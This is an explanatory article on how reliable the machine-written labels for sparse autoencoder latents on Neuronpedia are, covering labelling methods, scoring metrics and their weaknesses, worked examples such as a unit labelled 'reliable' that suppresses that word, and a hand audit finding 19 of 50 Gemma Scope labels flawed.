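# How reliable are the automatic labels on sparse autoencoder latents in public feature browsers?

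## What a latent is, and what its label claims

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts people can understand. Each part, called a latent, is a unit whose value is zero on most text and positive on some. The full set of latents in one SAE, called its dictionary, often contains tens of thousands and sometimes millions. That is too many to inspect by hand, so a second language model writes a short description of each one, such as "mathematical terms" or "misspelled words". Public websites show these descriptions beside the latents. On Neuronpedia, the largest such site, visitors can search the descriptions, read the passages they are based on, and raise or lower a latent's value to change what a model writes.

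Papers call such a description an explanation, an interpretation or an annotation, but "label" is plainer and implies less. Many papers also write "feature" where "latent" is more exact. "Feature" can mean either the unit in the SAE or the concept that the unit may represent, and it is uncertain how well the two match. Researchers use labels to find latents on a given subject, to choose which latents to amplify, and to support claims about what a model represents, and each use requires something different from a label.

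### From neurons to latents

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. The obvious unit to study inside a layer is the neuron. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of labelling methods, defines a neuron as one intermediate dimension of a layer's feed-forward block and counts it as firing when its value is positive. A single neuron often fires on unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and no short description fits them.

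Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic suggest superposition as one likely cause. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works as long as few concepts are present at once, because one can then still tell which combination produced a given vector.

They also show that a neuron can become polysemantic without any superposition. In their example, a neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common situations, A to D, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two, which lowers the loss to ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the mixed neuron.

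An SAE looks for the combinations directly. It takes an activation vector h and computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. The matrix W_enc has one row for each latent, b_enc is a list of offsets, and f, in the simplest design, replaces negative values with zero. The result z holds one number per latent, its activation on that token. The second line is the decoder, which approximately rebuilds the original vector as ĥ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is the i-th column of W_dec. This column is the latent's decoder direction, which is multiplied by the latent's activation and added to the rebuilt vector. If three latents are active on a token, at 6.0, 1.5 and 0.4, the rebuilt vector is b_dec plus 6.0 times the first latent's direction, 1.5 times the second's and 0.4 times the third's.

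The dictionary has many more latents than h has dimensions, so in general a vector could be written as a sum of their directions in infinitely many ways. Sparsity narrows the choice by allowing only a handful of latents to be active at once. *DECODE* (2026) puts the usual share at under 1% of latents per input. Bricken and colleagues obtained sparsity by training to minimize the squared error between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail. In that dictionary, 168 latents never fired on 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million.

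This training objective has no term for meaning or for what the language model later does with the activation, so whether a latent is readable has to be tested. One of the authors rated 162 neurons and latents, without knowing which were which, on a rubric where a score above 8 meant quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, and the median stretch of a latent's activation range scored 12. So the latents were much easier to describe than the neurons, at least for one rater and a one-layer model.

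The encoder determines when a latent fires, and the decoder what it adds. A label based on text where the latent fired is evidence about the encoder, so any claim about the decoder's effect is an inference from that evidence.

### How a latent gets its label

The standard procedure starts from text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) still describes this activation-based approach as predominant. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI, give the fullest account of it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).

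1. Run a corpus through the language model and the SAE, and record which latents fire on which tokens. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text in blocks of 256.
2. For each latent, keep a set of passages on which it fired. Commonly these are the top-activating examples, the passages with the highest activations.
3. Show the passages to an explainer model, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description of what they share. Paulo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B forty passages of 32 tokens each, and listed the strength of each activation beneath the passage.
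4. Give the finished label to a judge model together with other passages, some that activate the latent and some that do not, and measure how well the label alone lets the judge tell them apart.

*DECODE* gives two simple examples. A latent that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" gets a label about mathematics, and one that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" gets a label about typing errors.

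Every step involves a choice that can change the label. The corpus determines which latents have any evidence to base a label on. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the latents in a 131,000-latent SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B never fired on their web text, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. On a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, these shares fell to 1% and 15%.

The label also depends on which passages the explainer model sees. One latent fired most strongly on the word "buffer". Given only the top-activating examples, the explainer model produced a label about buffers, things that separate or protect, and the judge sorted 74% of passages correctly with it. Given examples from across the whole activation range, it produced a broader label that included buffs (enthusiasts) and the television character Buffy, and the judge's score rose to 93%. For a second latent, the strongest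 examples were about food, and the label based on them scored 89%. The wider sample led the explainer model to a label about prepositions and possession, which scored 54%, hardly better than chance. Labels from the wider sample scored better on average in these tests, but any single latent may have a broader use than its narrow label suggests, or a clear pattern that its vague label misses.

More recent set-ups combine top-activating examples with examples from across the activation range. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer model receives up to ten top-activating examples and five from each quarter of the range. The test passages come from separate articles, and two language models each judge the labels that the other wrote.

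### From GPT-2 neurons to millions of latents

The method predates its use on SAEs. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an earlier OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion parameters. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the team ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 XL, gave GPT-4 the top 20 for each neuron to label, then had GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from the label. OpenAI published labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 labels, well under 1% of the total, scored 0.8 or more on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority scored poorly and that human labels were still better.

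Polysemantic neurons made that result hard to interpret, because a bad score could mean either that GPT-4 had missed a pattern or that there was no single pattern to find. Five months later, Bricken and colleagues applied the same procedure to SAE latents, using Anthropic's Claude to write the labels and predict activations from them. They tested each label on 60 unseen snippets of nine tokens, and drew half the snippets from across the latent's whole activation range, since many neurons look coherent only in their strongest examples. Claude predicted activations markedly better for latents than for neurons. It also used the labels to predict which tokens a latent or neuron would make more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance.

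Cost was then an obstacle to labelling every latent. In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with around $200,000 using earlier methods. Most of the saving came from cheaper ways of scoring the labels. Paulo and colleagues then labelled millions of latents for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and released the labels together with Neuronpedia. The 2024 prices are now out of date, but they explain why the public sites filled up with machine-written labels so quickly. Paulo and colleagues also found that labels from Llama 3.1 70B scored about as well as human ones. That would be progress since 2023, although the human labels in EleutherAI's original comparison came from one researcher and covered only 35 latents.

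### What the scores measure

Simulation is the original score. The judge model sees a label and a passage and predicts, token by token, how strongly the latent fires. With a for the true activations and s for the simulated ones, the score is their Pearson correlation over all tokens:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)²]

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the latent, and 0 means they have no linear relation to it.

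Paulo and colleagues argued for a simpler view in which a label is a classifier: a rule that sorts text into passages where the latent should fire and passages where it should not. The detection score tests this directly. The judge sees the label and a handful of passages and answers yes or no for each. A common way to turn the answers into a number is balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of activating passages accepted + share of other passages rejected)

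Suppose a judge uses a label to correctly accept 9 of 10 activating passages and reject 6 of 10 others. Its balanced accuracy is (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75. With an empty label such as "text", the judge would accept every passage and score (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, which is chance. Balancing matters because test sets often contain unequal numbers of activating and other passages. EleutherAI used 50 activating and 20 other passages per latent, so the label "text" would reach a plain accuracy of 71%. Some papers instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the judge ranks a random activating passage above a random other one. AUROC is also 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect score.

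A score of 0.75 sounds better than it is for someone searching with the label. If the latent fires in one passage out of a thousand, a judge with the same error rates would accept about 400 of the thousand, and at most one of those would activate the latent. The test's difficulty depends on which non-activating passages it includes, and randomly drawn ones are usually easy to reject.

In fuzzing, the judge answers the same yes-or-no question about marked tokens. For the label "words related to American football positions", it should accept a passage with "tight end" marked and reject one with "about" marked. Fuzzing and detection scores can differ widely. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is below chance. Its label described verbs that link a subject to additional information. With that label, the judge could recognise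 the right word once it was marked, but could not tell which passages would contain an active one. Another latent had a label about web addresses with query parameters, and scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the judge could spot an address but could not say which part of it the latent fired on.

Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the label and each passage into vectors, then ranks the passages by their similarity to the label, without any reasoning by a judge. The score is the AUROC of that ranking.

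All four scores concern the text on which a latent fires. The intervention score of Paulo and colleagues concerns its effect. They let the language model continue a set of prompts twice, once untouched and once with the latent altered, and ask how much more probable a judge model finds the label after reading the altered text:

S = average of [log p(label | altered text) − log p(label | untouched text)]

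A strong enough intervention makes any model repeat one word, which is trivial to label. Interventions are therefore compared only at equal strength, measured as the average KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention.

Human ratings give some check on the first four. Paulo and colleagues compared the automatic scores with people's ratings, on a four-point scale, of how well 81 labels fitted passages.

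| Score | Question behind it | Rank correlation with human ratings | Estimated cost per 100,000 latents (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How strongly does the latent fire on each token? | 0.60 | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Detection | Does the latent fire anywhere in this passage? | 0.59 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Are the marked tokens the active ones? | 0.69 | $676 |
| Embedding | Is this passage similar to the label? | 0.32 | about $50 |

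Fuzzing does best in the table, but later work gives reasons for caution. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia for 500 random latents of GPT-2 small. Most activating passages there have the strongest token exactly in the middle. Answering yes whenever the middle token is marked, without using the label, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models that judged the runs. Neuronpedia had not stored which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the code, and under a different assumption about them the rule's accuracy drops to 0.880. In the few cases where the rule was wrong, the judges rarely gave the rule's answer, so they probably did use the labels, but a high fuzzing score on such data can't prove that.

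van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, asked whether a latent keeps its score when the incidental choices change. They measured what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between latents, where 1 would be perfect reliability and less than 0.5 counts as poor. Detection held up well when they reworded the labels (0.82 and 0.93 on two models), and fuzzing did not (0.24 and 0.27). When they drew a new random set of activating examples from the same corpus, even detection fell to 0.18 and 0.07. Average scores over many latents moved little. A score averaged over a whole dictionary can therefore be fairly steady while the number beside any one label is mostly noise, and a visitor to a feature browser looks at one label at a time.

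### Four claims in one phrase

Take a latent whose label is "days of the week". A reader may take from it any of these:

- The latent fires on all text that mentions days of the week, and only on such text.
- Turning the latent up makes the model write about days of the week.
- This latent, out of all those in the dictionary, is the one for days of the week.
- The description still holds for other kinds of input, for another dictionary, or for a later version of the model.

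Each of these can be true while the others are false, and each needs its own test.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) made the "all and only" claim exact by requiring that, for every input, the activation is above zero if and only if the input belongs to the set of texts that the label describes. A label can fail this test by being too broad or too narrow. For a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", an example from EleutherAI, the label "the word stop" is too broad and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Huang and colleagues tested for both failures on 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. They had a language model write sentences that fitted each label, and they searched a corpus for text on which the neuron fired. The neurons fired on 64% of the text that fitted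 their labels, and 50% of the text that activated them fitted the labels. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on a sentence with "Wednesday" but did not fire on one with "Thursday".

These were among the best-scoring labels in the whole release, and Huang and colleagues explain how that can happen. A neuron might fire only on "2000" but have the label "years 2000 and 2001", which is half wrong. The simulation score came from five top-activating passages and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about half a percent, so the score would almost never reflect the mistake. SAE latents may well do better than these neurons, which were polysemantic to begin with, but the weakness comes from how passages are sampled, so it applies to latents too. A label can also cover every example by listing several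 different meanings. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) guards against this with a filtering prompt that has the judge mark down such labels, even when every example matches one item on the list.

Turning a latent up tests whether it causes the model to produce the labelled kind of text. Bricken and colleagues held that in a useful dictionary, a latent's effects should be interpretable and agree with the conditions under which it fires. In their one-layer model, holding a latent at a high value did produce text that matched its interpretation. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the labelled GPT-2 XL neurons carried the concepts in their labels. One of their tests used the prompt "The year after Y is", which the model completes correctly. If a neuron carries the year, then giving it the value it has for a different year should change the answer to the year after that one.

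Some latents have a clear effect on the model's output but no clear trigger in its input. Paulo and colleagues describe one in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. The text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score is 0.6. EleutherAI found a latent that fired on assorted function words and punctuation, so the explainer model had little to describe until it was given the tokens the latent promotes, "her", "she" and "herself". An accurate label based only on the input would have been "function words and punctuation", and someone looking for a latent to steer gendered pronouns would have missed it. Across many latents, Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores, so a good score on the input side is no reason to expect a good one on the output side.

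*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that a label can describe its latent adequately without identifying it, because many other latents may fit the same description. This is the reverse of polysemanticity, in which one unit has many meanings. For example, in one of the larger dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues, more than a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the", each in its own kind of context. A detection test against random passages will not reveal the problem, since a random passage rarely activates a closely related latent. The test in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds up to 50 harder passages per latent, on which the latent does not fire but another with a similar decoder direction does. On these passages, a label helps the judge only if it captures the difference between the two latents.

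Finally, a label summarises one latent's behaviour on one corpus, but readers apply it to other text too. OpenAI warned in 2023 that even high-scoring labels could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe a correlation and not the mechanism behind it. Some change between corpora is legitimate, since a latent specialised in prose may not activate on computer code. However, Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten latents with the best simulation scores on each of two general collections of web text and found less overlap than chance would predict, which specialisation does not easily explain.

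A latent's number is only its position in one trained SAE, so it can't be used to carry a label over to another dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for DNA sequences, number 2,937 in the dictionary they studied most, had a close counterpart in a second run, with a correlation of 0.92 between their activations. The counterpart was number 3,680, so a label filed under the old number would be attached to an unrelated latent in the second run. Not every latent has so close a counterpart, and finding one requires comparing activations or directions because comparing labels is not enough.

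## How Neuronpedia makes and shares labels

Every latent on Neuronpedia has an address made up of a model, a source and a number. The documentation of Neuronpedia's Python library gives the example gemma-2-2b/3-gemmascope-att-16k/4232. This is latent 4,232 of an SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on attention activations in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. The SAE is part of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Each label belongs to one address, but an address can have several labels, which different models may have written at different times.

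### The site and its history

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. According to Lin's *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025), the project started with OpenAI's data and code and soon became a game in which players wrote labels for neurons. Players submitted over 10,000 labels, and half of them received a higher automatic score than GPT-4's, which is consistent with players and GPT-4 being about equally good by that measure.

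In early 2024 Lin closed the game and rebuilt the site for researchers, with the interpretability researcher Joseph Bloom advising on its direction. The public API, which lets other programs fetch the site's data, opened in March 2024. On 31 March 2025, Lin released the site's code and more than four terabytes of its data. The site then covered 11 models, with over 60 million latents and similar units, over 50 million labels and over 3 billion recorded activations. These totals suggest that millions of the units had no label, especially since some latents have more than one.

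Decode Research builds and operates Neuronpedia and does not guarantee that anything on the site is correct, according to the site's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025). In October 2026, Neuronpedia's home page listed Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and Anthropic among its supporters. The site now covers about forty models, from GPT-2 small to DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Visitors can search over 50 million latents and other vectors by label or by running text through a model. The label search compares the visitor's words with the text of the labels. The other search lists the latents that fire most strongly on a passage, so it doesn't depend on labels. It needs a running copy of the model and the SAE, and the site does not offer it for every dictionary. For example, Neuronpedia's *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B* can be searched only by label.

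The site also offers steering and can draw attribution graphs, which trace how a model's internal units contributed to its output on one prompt. Besides SAEs, Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes tools for 8.6 million neurons and over 36,000 attention heads. Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations directly into sentences, are among the newest tools. The site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced them in May 2026 in a post that also introduced more SAEs.

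### What the explainer model sees

Neuronpedia names the method and model that produced each label beneath it. The oldest method is OpenAI's from 2023, which Lin adapted to newer models, according to Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page. The explainer model receives each passage with one token per line and the activation beside each token. EleutherAI replaced this format with running text in which double angle brackets mark the most active tokens. Neuronpedia offers a method in this style, eleuther_acts_top20, whose name suggests that it uses the twenty strongest examples. This method can produce long labels. One that Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote for Neuronpedia has about forty words on nouns ending in "-ers", with "manufacturers" and "lecturers" among the examples, and then adds a second pattern for "-er".

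Lin wanted shorter labels and also thought that the older methods overlooked what a latent does to the model's output. In June 2025 Lin presented a replacement in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025). This method, np_max-act-logits, gives the explainer model four things:

- the token on which the unit fires most strongly in each passage;
- the token that comes immediately after it;
- the ten tokens whose scores the unit raises most;
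- the passages themselves, cut to 24 tokens around the strongest one.

The scores in the third item are logits, the numbers a language model gives to every possible next token before turning them into probabilities.

Lin gives three examples, all from transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs. The old method labeled one unit as a mixture of places, political words and code. The tokens that the unit promotes were all cities, and the new method labeled it "cities". A second unit's old label was 23 words long and, according to Lin, somewhat inaccurate. Its new label was "sounds". For a third unit, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced only "citation numbers" with the old method. The new method showed that the next token was always "8", and the label became "say 8".

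The third label, "say 8", is based on the unit firing just before an 8 in the text, although it reads like a claim about the unit's effect. Lin remarks that the tokens the unit promotes have nothing to do with the number 8. The unit may well help produce the 8 through later layers, but only an experiment that changes its activation could establish that.

Lin also expected the method to miss subtle patterns across longer passages, because it relies mainly on lists of tokens. He had not yet found such a case. He ran the method on the transcoders for layers 16 to 25 of Gemma 2 2B, where its labels became the default in attribution graphs. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* page describes the method as an attempt to replicate the labelling Anthropic used for its own attribution graphs.

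A simpler version, *np_max-act*, leaves out the logits. Its Neuronpedia page lists labels such as "many", "their" and "office", mostly from Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a few from GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and others. These labels are quick to read but leave out most of what would distinguish one latent from another. For example, "cute" appears three times on that page, for latents in layers 19, 23 and 27 of the same Llama model.

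A newer method includes the logits again but gives the explainer model fewer instructions and relies more on its judgement. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* page recommends it for models at the level of Gemini 2.0 Flash or better, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote all the recent labels listed there. One of them, for a unit of a Gemma 3 27B transcoder, contains the explainer model's entire working instead of a label. It is hundreds of words long, repeats the instruction to use 3 to 20 words, and breaks off in the middle of another attempt. Neuronpedia's page for a Gemma 3 SAE latent contains similar leaked working. Two cases are too few to show how common this is, but a simple length limit would have caught both.

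### Second opinions, scores and votes

Neuronpedia keeps several labels for the same unit, so readers can see how much a label depends on the model that wrote it. In the table below, both labels in each row were made with the same method, except in the third row.

| Unit | One label | Another label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B (first generation), layer 6, latent 3,553 | "names of places or locations" (GPT-4o) | "statements or discussions related to economic agreements or negotiations" (GPT-4o mini) |
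| Gemma 2 2B, layer 0, latent 1 | "con" (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | "science/tech" (GPT-4.1 nano) |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version, layer 9, latent 28,105 | "instances of the word 'reliable' and its context in discussions of dependability or trustworthiness" (GPT-4o mini) | "reliable followed by a description" (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) |
| GPT-2 small, layer 0, neuron 0 | "words that indicate personal names or locations" (GPT-4 Turbo) | "mentions of a specific NBA player", with repeated numerals and ASCII art (GPT-5) |

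In the first row, the passage Neuronpedia shows with both labels cites the journal *Science of the Total Environment*, which is neither a place nor an economic agreement. In the second row, the passage contains the word "non-consecutively". The label "con" describes part of that word, while "science/tech" describes the kind of text around it. "Con" is more plausible for a latent in the model's lowest layer, where little information from other words has arrived yet. The third latent's two labels are compatible, but only the second includes what follows the word. The fourth unit is a neuron, so it may be polysemantic, and both labels could be partly right.

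The examples on the *oai_token-act-pair* page are not random. They include three latents with labels from more than one model, and the models agreed on two of them, one about credit ratings and one about small and medium-sized businesses.

Labels that agree can still be wrong. Neuronpedia has two labels for one SAE latent, both about visual content and other technical matters. The latent's three strongest examples are the words "tests", "hooks" and "drawings", all plurals. The ten tokens it promotes most are fragments such as "hips", "mith", "poons", "pring" and "ettings", and all ten become English words with an "s" in front, as in "ships", "smith", "spoons", "spring" and "settings". Three examples are too few to establish what the latent responds to, but the letter "s" explains these lists much better than visual content does, and neither label mentions it.

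A score could help readers spot a bad label, but many labels have none. Neuronpedia shows "No Scores" under both labels on the neuron's page and, in 2026, under a label for a latent of Pythia 70M, a small model from EleutherAI. There seems to be no published count of how many labels have a score, though there are enough scores for Chen's study of fuzzing.

Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page explains how the site calculates the fuzzing score. The judge sees 100 passages that activate the latent, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that do not, with random tokens marked. The score is the balanced accuracy. If the judge's true accuracy is 0.80 on both kinds of passage and its answers are independent, the standard error is

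√[0.8 × 0.2 / 200] ≈ 0.028

so about 95% of runs would give a score between 0.74 and 0.86. A difference of a few hundredths between two labels is therefore no reason to prefer one of them, even before one considers the weaknesses of fuzzing itself.

Visitors can add labels more easily than they can correct them. A unit's page has a menu of methods and models and a button that generates another label, which appears beside the old one with the name of the user who requested it. Labels from the site's own automated runs carry the note "Triggered by @bot". In its older *SAE Features* documentation, Neuronpedia also invites users to write their own labels and vote on existing ones, and the site's terms of use still provide for both. However, the neuron's page shows no vote tally beside its two labels, so a visitor can't tell which one others preferred.

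### The page of the unit labelled "reliable"

The page for unit 712 of the source 1-CLT-HP, in layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, shows particularly clearly what a label can leave out. CLT stands for cross-layer transcoder, and HP presumably for Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, whose transcoders the site hosts. An SAE reconstructs its input vector, whereas a transcoder takes the vector that enters a feed-forward block and predicts what the block will add to the model's activations. In the cross-layer version, a unit also contributes to the predictions for all later layers. Its units are otherwise much like SAE latents. Most are inactive on any given token, and the site labels them in the same way.

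At the top of the page, Neuronpedia gives the unit's label as "reliable", the method as np_max-act and the explainer model as Gemini 2.0 Flash. This method gave Gemini the tokens that activated the unit most strongly and the text around them, but no information about the unit's output. The page then describes the text sample, which contains 16,384 passages of 128 tokens each (about 2.1 million tokens) from the Pile, a public text collection. The unit is active on 0.028% of tokens, or roughly 590 tokens if that figure comes from the same sample.

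Next come two lists of tokens with output weights. Feature browsers usually calculate such a weight as the dot product of the unit's decoder direction d with the vector u_t that the model uses to score token t:

w_t = d · u_t

When the weight is positive, the unit directly raises the score of that token as the next one, and when it is negative, the unit lowers it. These are the ten most negative weights for unit 712:

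| Token | Weight |
|---|---|
| "reliable" | −0.95 |
| "Reliable" | −0.87 |
| "reliable", with a space before it | −0.87 |
| "dependable" | −0.82 |
| "liability" | −0.81 |
| "unreliable" | −0.80 |
| "Reliable", with a space before it | −0.75 |
| "reliability" | −0.72 |
| "liable" | −0.71 |
| "MERCIAL" | −0.66 |

The most positive weights are on Arabic words, pieces of computer code and fragments of other languages, with no evident theme. The unit fires on "reliable", and its direct effect is to make "reliable" and several related words less likely to come next. The label correctly describes the input but omits this effect. Someone who turned the unit up to get text about reliability might get less of it.

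The list contains both synonyms of "reliable", such as "dependable", and words that only look similar, such as "liability". A possible explanation is that English seldom repeats an adjective immediately, so lowering the chance of a word that has just occurred helps the model. A second unit of the same kind, number 2,016 in layer 0, fits this explanation. Neuronpedia labels it "explains", which is also the token with its most negative weight. Two units are not enough to establish a general rule.

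The weights are also limited because they cover only the direct path from the unit to the output. Gemma 2 2B has 24 more layers after layer 1, and any of them could alter or reverse the effect. A cross-layer unit also has a separate decoder direction for each layer it contributes to, but the page lists only one set of weights and has no configuration details to show which direction they came from. Regardless of these limits, the label would be incomplete because it doesn't describe the unit's effect on the output.

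The method that uses logits would not have solved the problem, because it gives the explainer model the most positive weights, which have no pattern for this unit, and leaves out the negative ones.

An SAE latent in layer 7, from a dictionary of 16,384, shows the opposite pattern on its Neuronpedia page. Its largest positive weights are for "reliability" (1.81) and "reliable" (1.74), with "dependable" (1.54) and the French "fiable" (1.40) further down the list. The difference fits how the two kinds of network work. When the current word is "reliable", the vector that an SAE must rebuild contains information about that word, so a latent that fires on it will often put the same information back. A transcoder has to predict what the model does next with that information, which may be to discourage repetition.

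A reader could not tell the difference from the labels alone. On Neuronpedia, another SAE latent, number 2,920 in layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, has the GPT-4o mini label "terms related to reliability and dependability in various contexts". Like the label of unit 712, it describes only the text on which the latent fires. Someone searching the labels for "reliable" could find either one, and would have to open its page and read the weights to learn what it does to the output.

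### Where a label goes next

Label search compares the query with the text of each label, so it returns a mislabeled latent for queries that match the label rather than what the latent represents. It doesn't return latents without labels. Someone who counts the results for a subject is therefore counting matching labels, and can't tell how many relevant latents the search missed.

Neuronpedia also shares its labels and activations through an API and, for some SAEs, as complete downloads, according to its *API and Exports* page. In June 2025 Lin reported a record of 100,000 API requests in a day. A label copied into a dataset or paper will not change if the site later gets a better one. If the copy omits the names of the method and the explainer model, readers also have no indication of what evidence the label was based on.

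Some researchers use the labels to describe a whole dictionary. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) mapped 16,384 Gemma Scope latents, sorted them into clusters and had a language model name the clusters. They concluded that a large number of the latents concern programming, probably because the training data contained so much code. Occasional labeling errors would hardly affect such a broad finding. But if the explainer model tends to give code labels to latents that respond to something else, adding more latents won't correct the mistake, and the cluster names will repeat it. OpenAI had also summarized labels this way in 2023, grouping GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons by similarity and asking GPT-4 to name each group (Willison, 2023).

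The map appears in a tutorial by researchers at Google, who also use labels there to choose latents for steering, with cats as an example. Unlike unit 712, the layer-7 latent for reliability at least has output weights suited to steering. Labels also affect the choice of SAE. On its *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page, which documents one set of its Gemma 3 SAEs, Google suggests visiting Neuronpedia to get a sense of which latents appear in dictionaries of different sizes.

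Neuronpedia also shows labels in attribution graphs, where each node represents a unit and pointing at a node displays the unit's label. The connections between nodes represent influence, but many of the labels describe only the text that activates the unit. If unit 712 appeared in a graph, its node would be labeled "reliable" even if the unit contributed to the answer by suppressing that word.

Labels can also be used as training data. One aim of the 2023 game was to collect enough human labels to train models to explain neurons accurately, and the terms of use still allow the export of users' labels for research. A model trained on the site's machine-written labels would probably learn to imitate them, including their tendency to describe only the input.

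Neuronpedia also hosts much of the material from other developers. OpenAI published its 2023 neuron labels in its own interactive paper, but its later SAEs for GPT-2 small are on Neuronpedia. The site also has an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B from the interpretability company Goodfire. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated at least one of that SAE's labels, "many", using Neuronpedia's own method, so a label on a Goodfire latent is not necessarily Goodfire's. Anthropic worked with Decode Research to bring attribution graphs to the site, which also displays the graphs Anthropic published for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For Gemma, visitors can enter a new prompt and see whether a unit behaves as its label suggests. They can't do this for the Claude graphs because Anthropic has not released Claude's weights, so they have to rely on the examples Anthropic chose to publish.

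## Fifty Gemma Scope labels checked by hand

Parkhamchuk and Payne judged 50 consecutive labels by hand to estimate how common bad labels are. Anyone who reads enough pages on Neuronpedia will find some, but examples collected that way can't show the rate. They did the work in the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI alignment research, and published the results on the forum LessWrong. The labels they judged came from Delphi, EleutherAI's open-source library for writing and scoring labels, which contains the code that Paulo and colleagues used.

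### Nineteen failures

The 50 latents were the first in a Gemma Scope SAE of about 16,000, trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The order of latents in an SAE has no meaning, so the first 50 should represent that dictionary about as well as a random 50 would. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote the labels from activations on 30 million tokens of text. Parkhamchuk and Payne also had a human label for each latent, and they judged Delphi's labels by five criteria. A label had to:

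- account for most of the latent's activations;
- fit into one or two brief sentences;
- hold up on edge cases and weaker activations;
- have a clear scope;
- state the latent's effect on the output, if it has a clear one.

A label that missed any of these counted as a failure, and 19 of the 50 did (38%).

Seven labels were too broad or too narrow, a problem the paper calls sensitivity. Delphi's label for latent 20, for example, was a long list of tokens that left out a pattern involving paragraph breaks. Another seven latents were output-centric, meaning that they are better described by the tokens they make the model produce than by the text that activates them. Latent 11 predicts that the next token will relate to applications, but Delphi described only the input because it doesn't show the explainer model which tokens a latent promotes.

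Two labels were wrong. Delphi described latent 36 as detecting "short substrings", but it fires on tokens that end in "u". Delphi's label for latent 6 was about the preposition "on", but that latent responds to nouns connected with television. The last three labels were accurate but unreadable. The label for latent 44 used 89 words to list markers for days of the week and time ranges, when 14 words about the timing of formal event announcements were enough.

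With only fifty labels, the 95% confidence interval for this dictionary's failure rate is wide, from about 26% to 52%. The intervals for the separate types of failure are even wider relative to their rates. They run from 7% to 26% for each of the two most common types and from 1% to 13% for factual errors. These intervals account only for sampling error. The rate could also differ with another layer, another explainer model or a more lenient reader.

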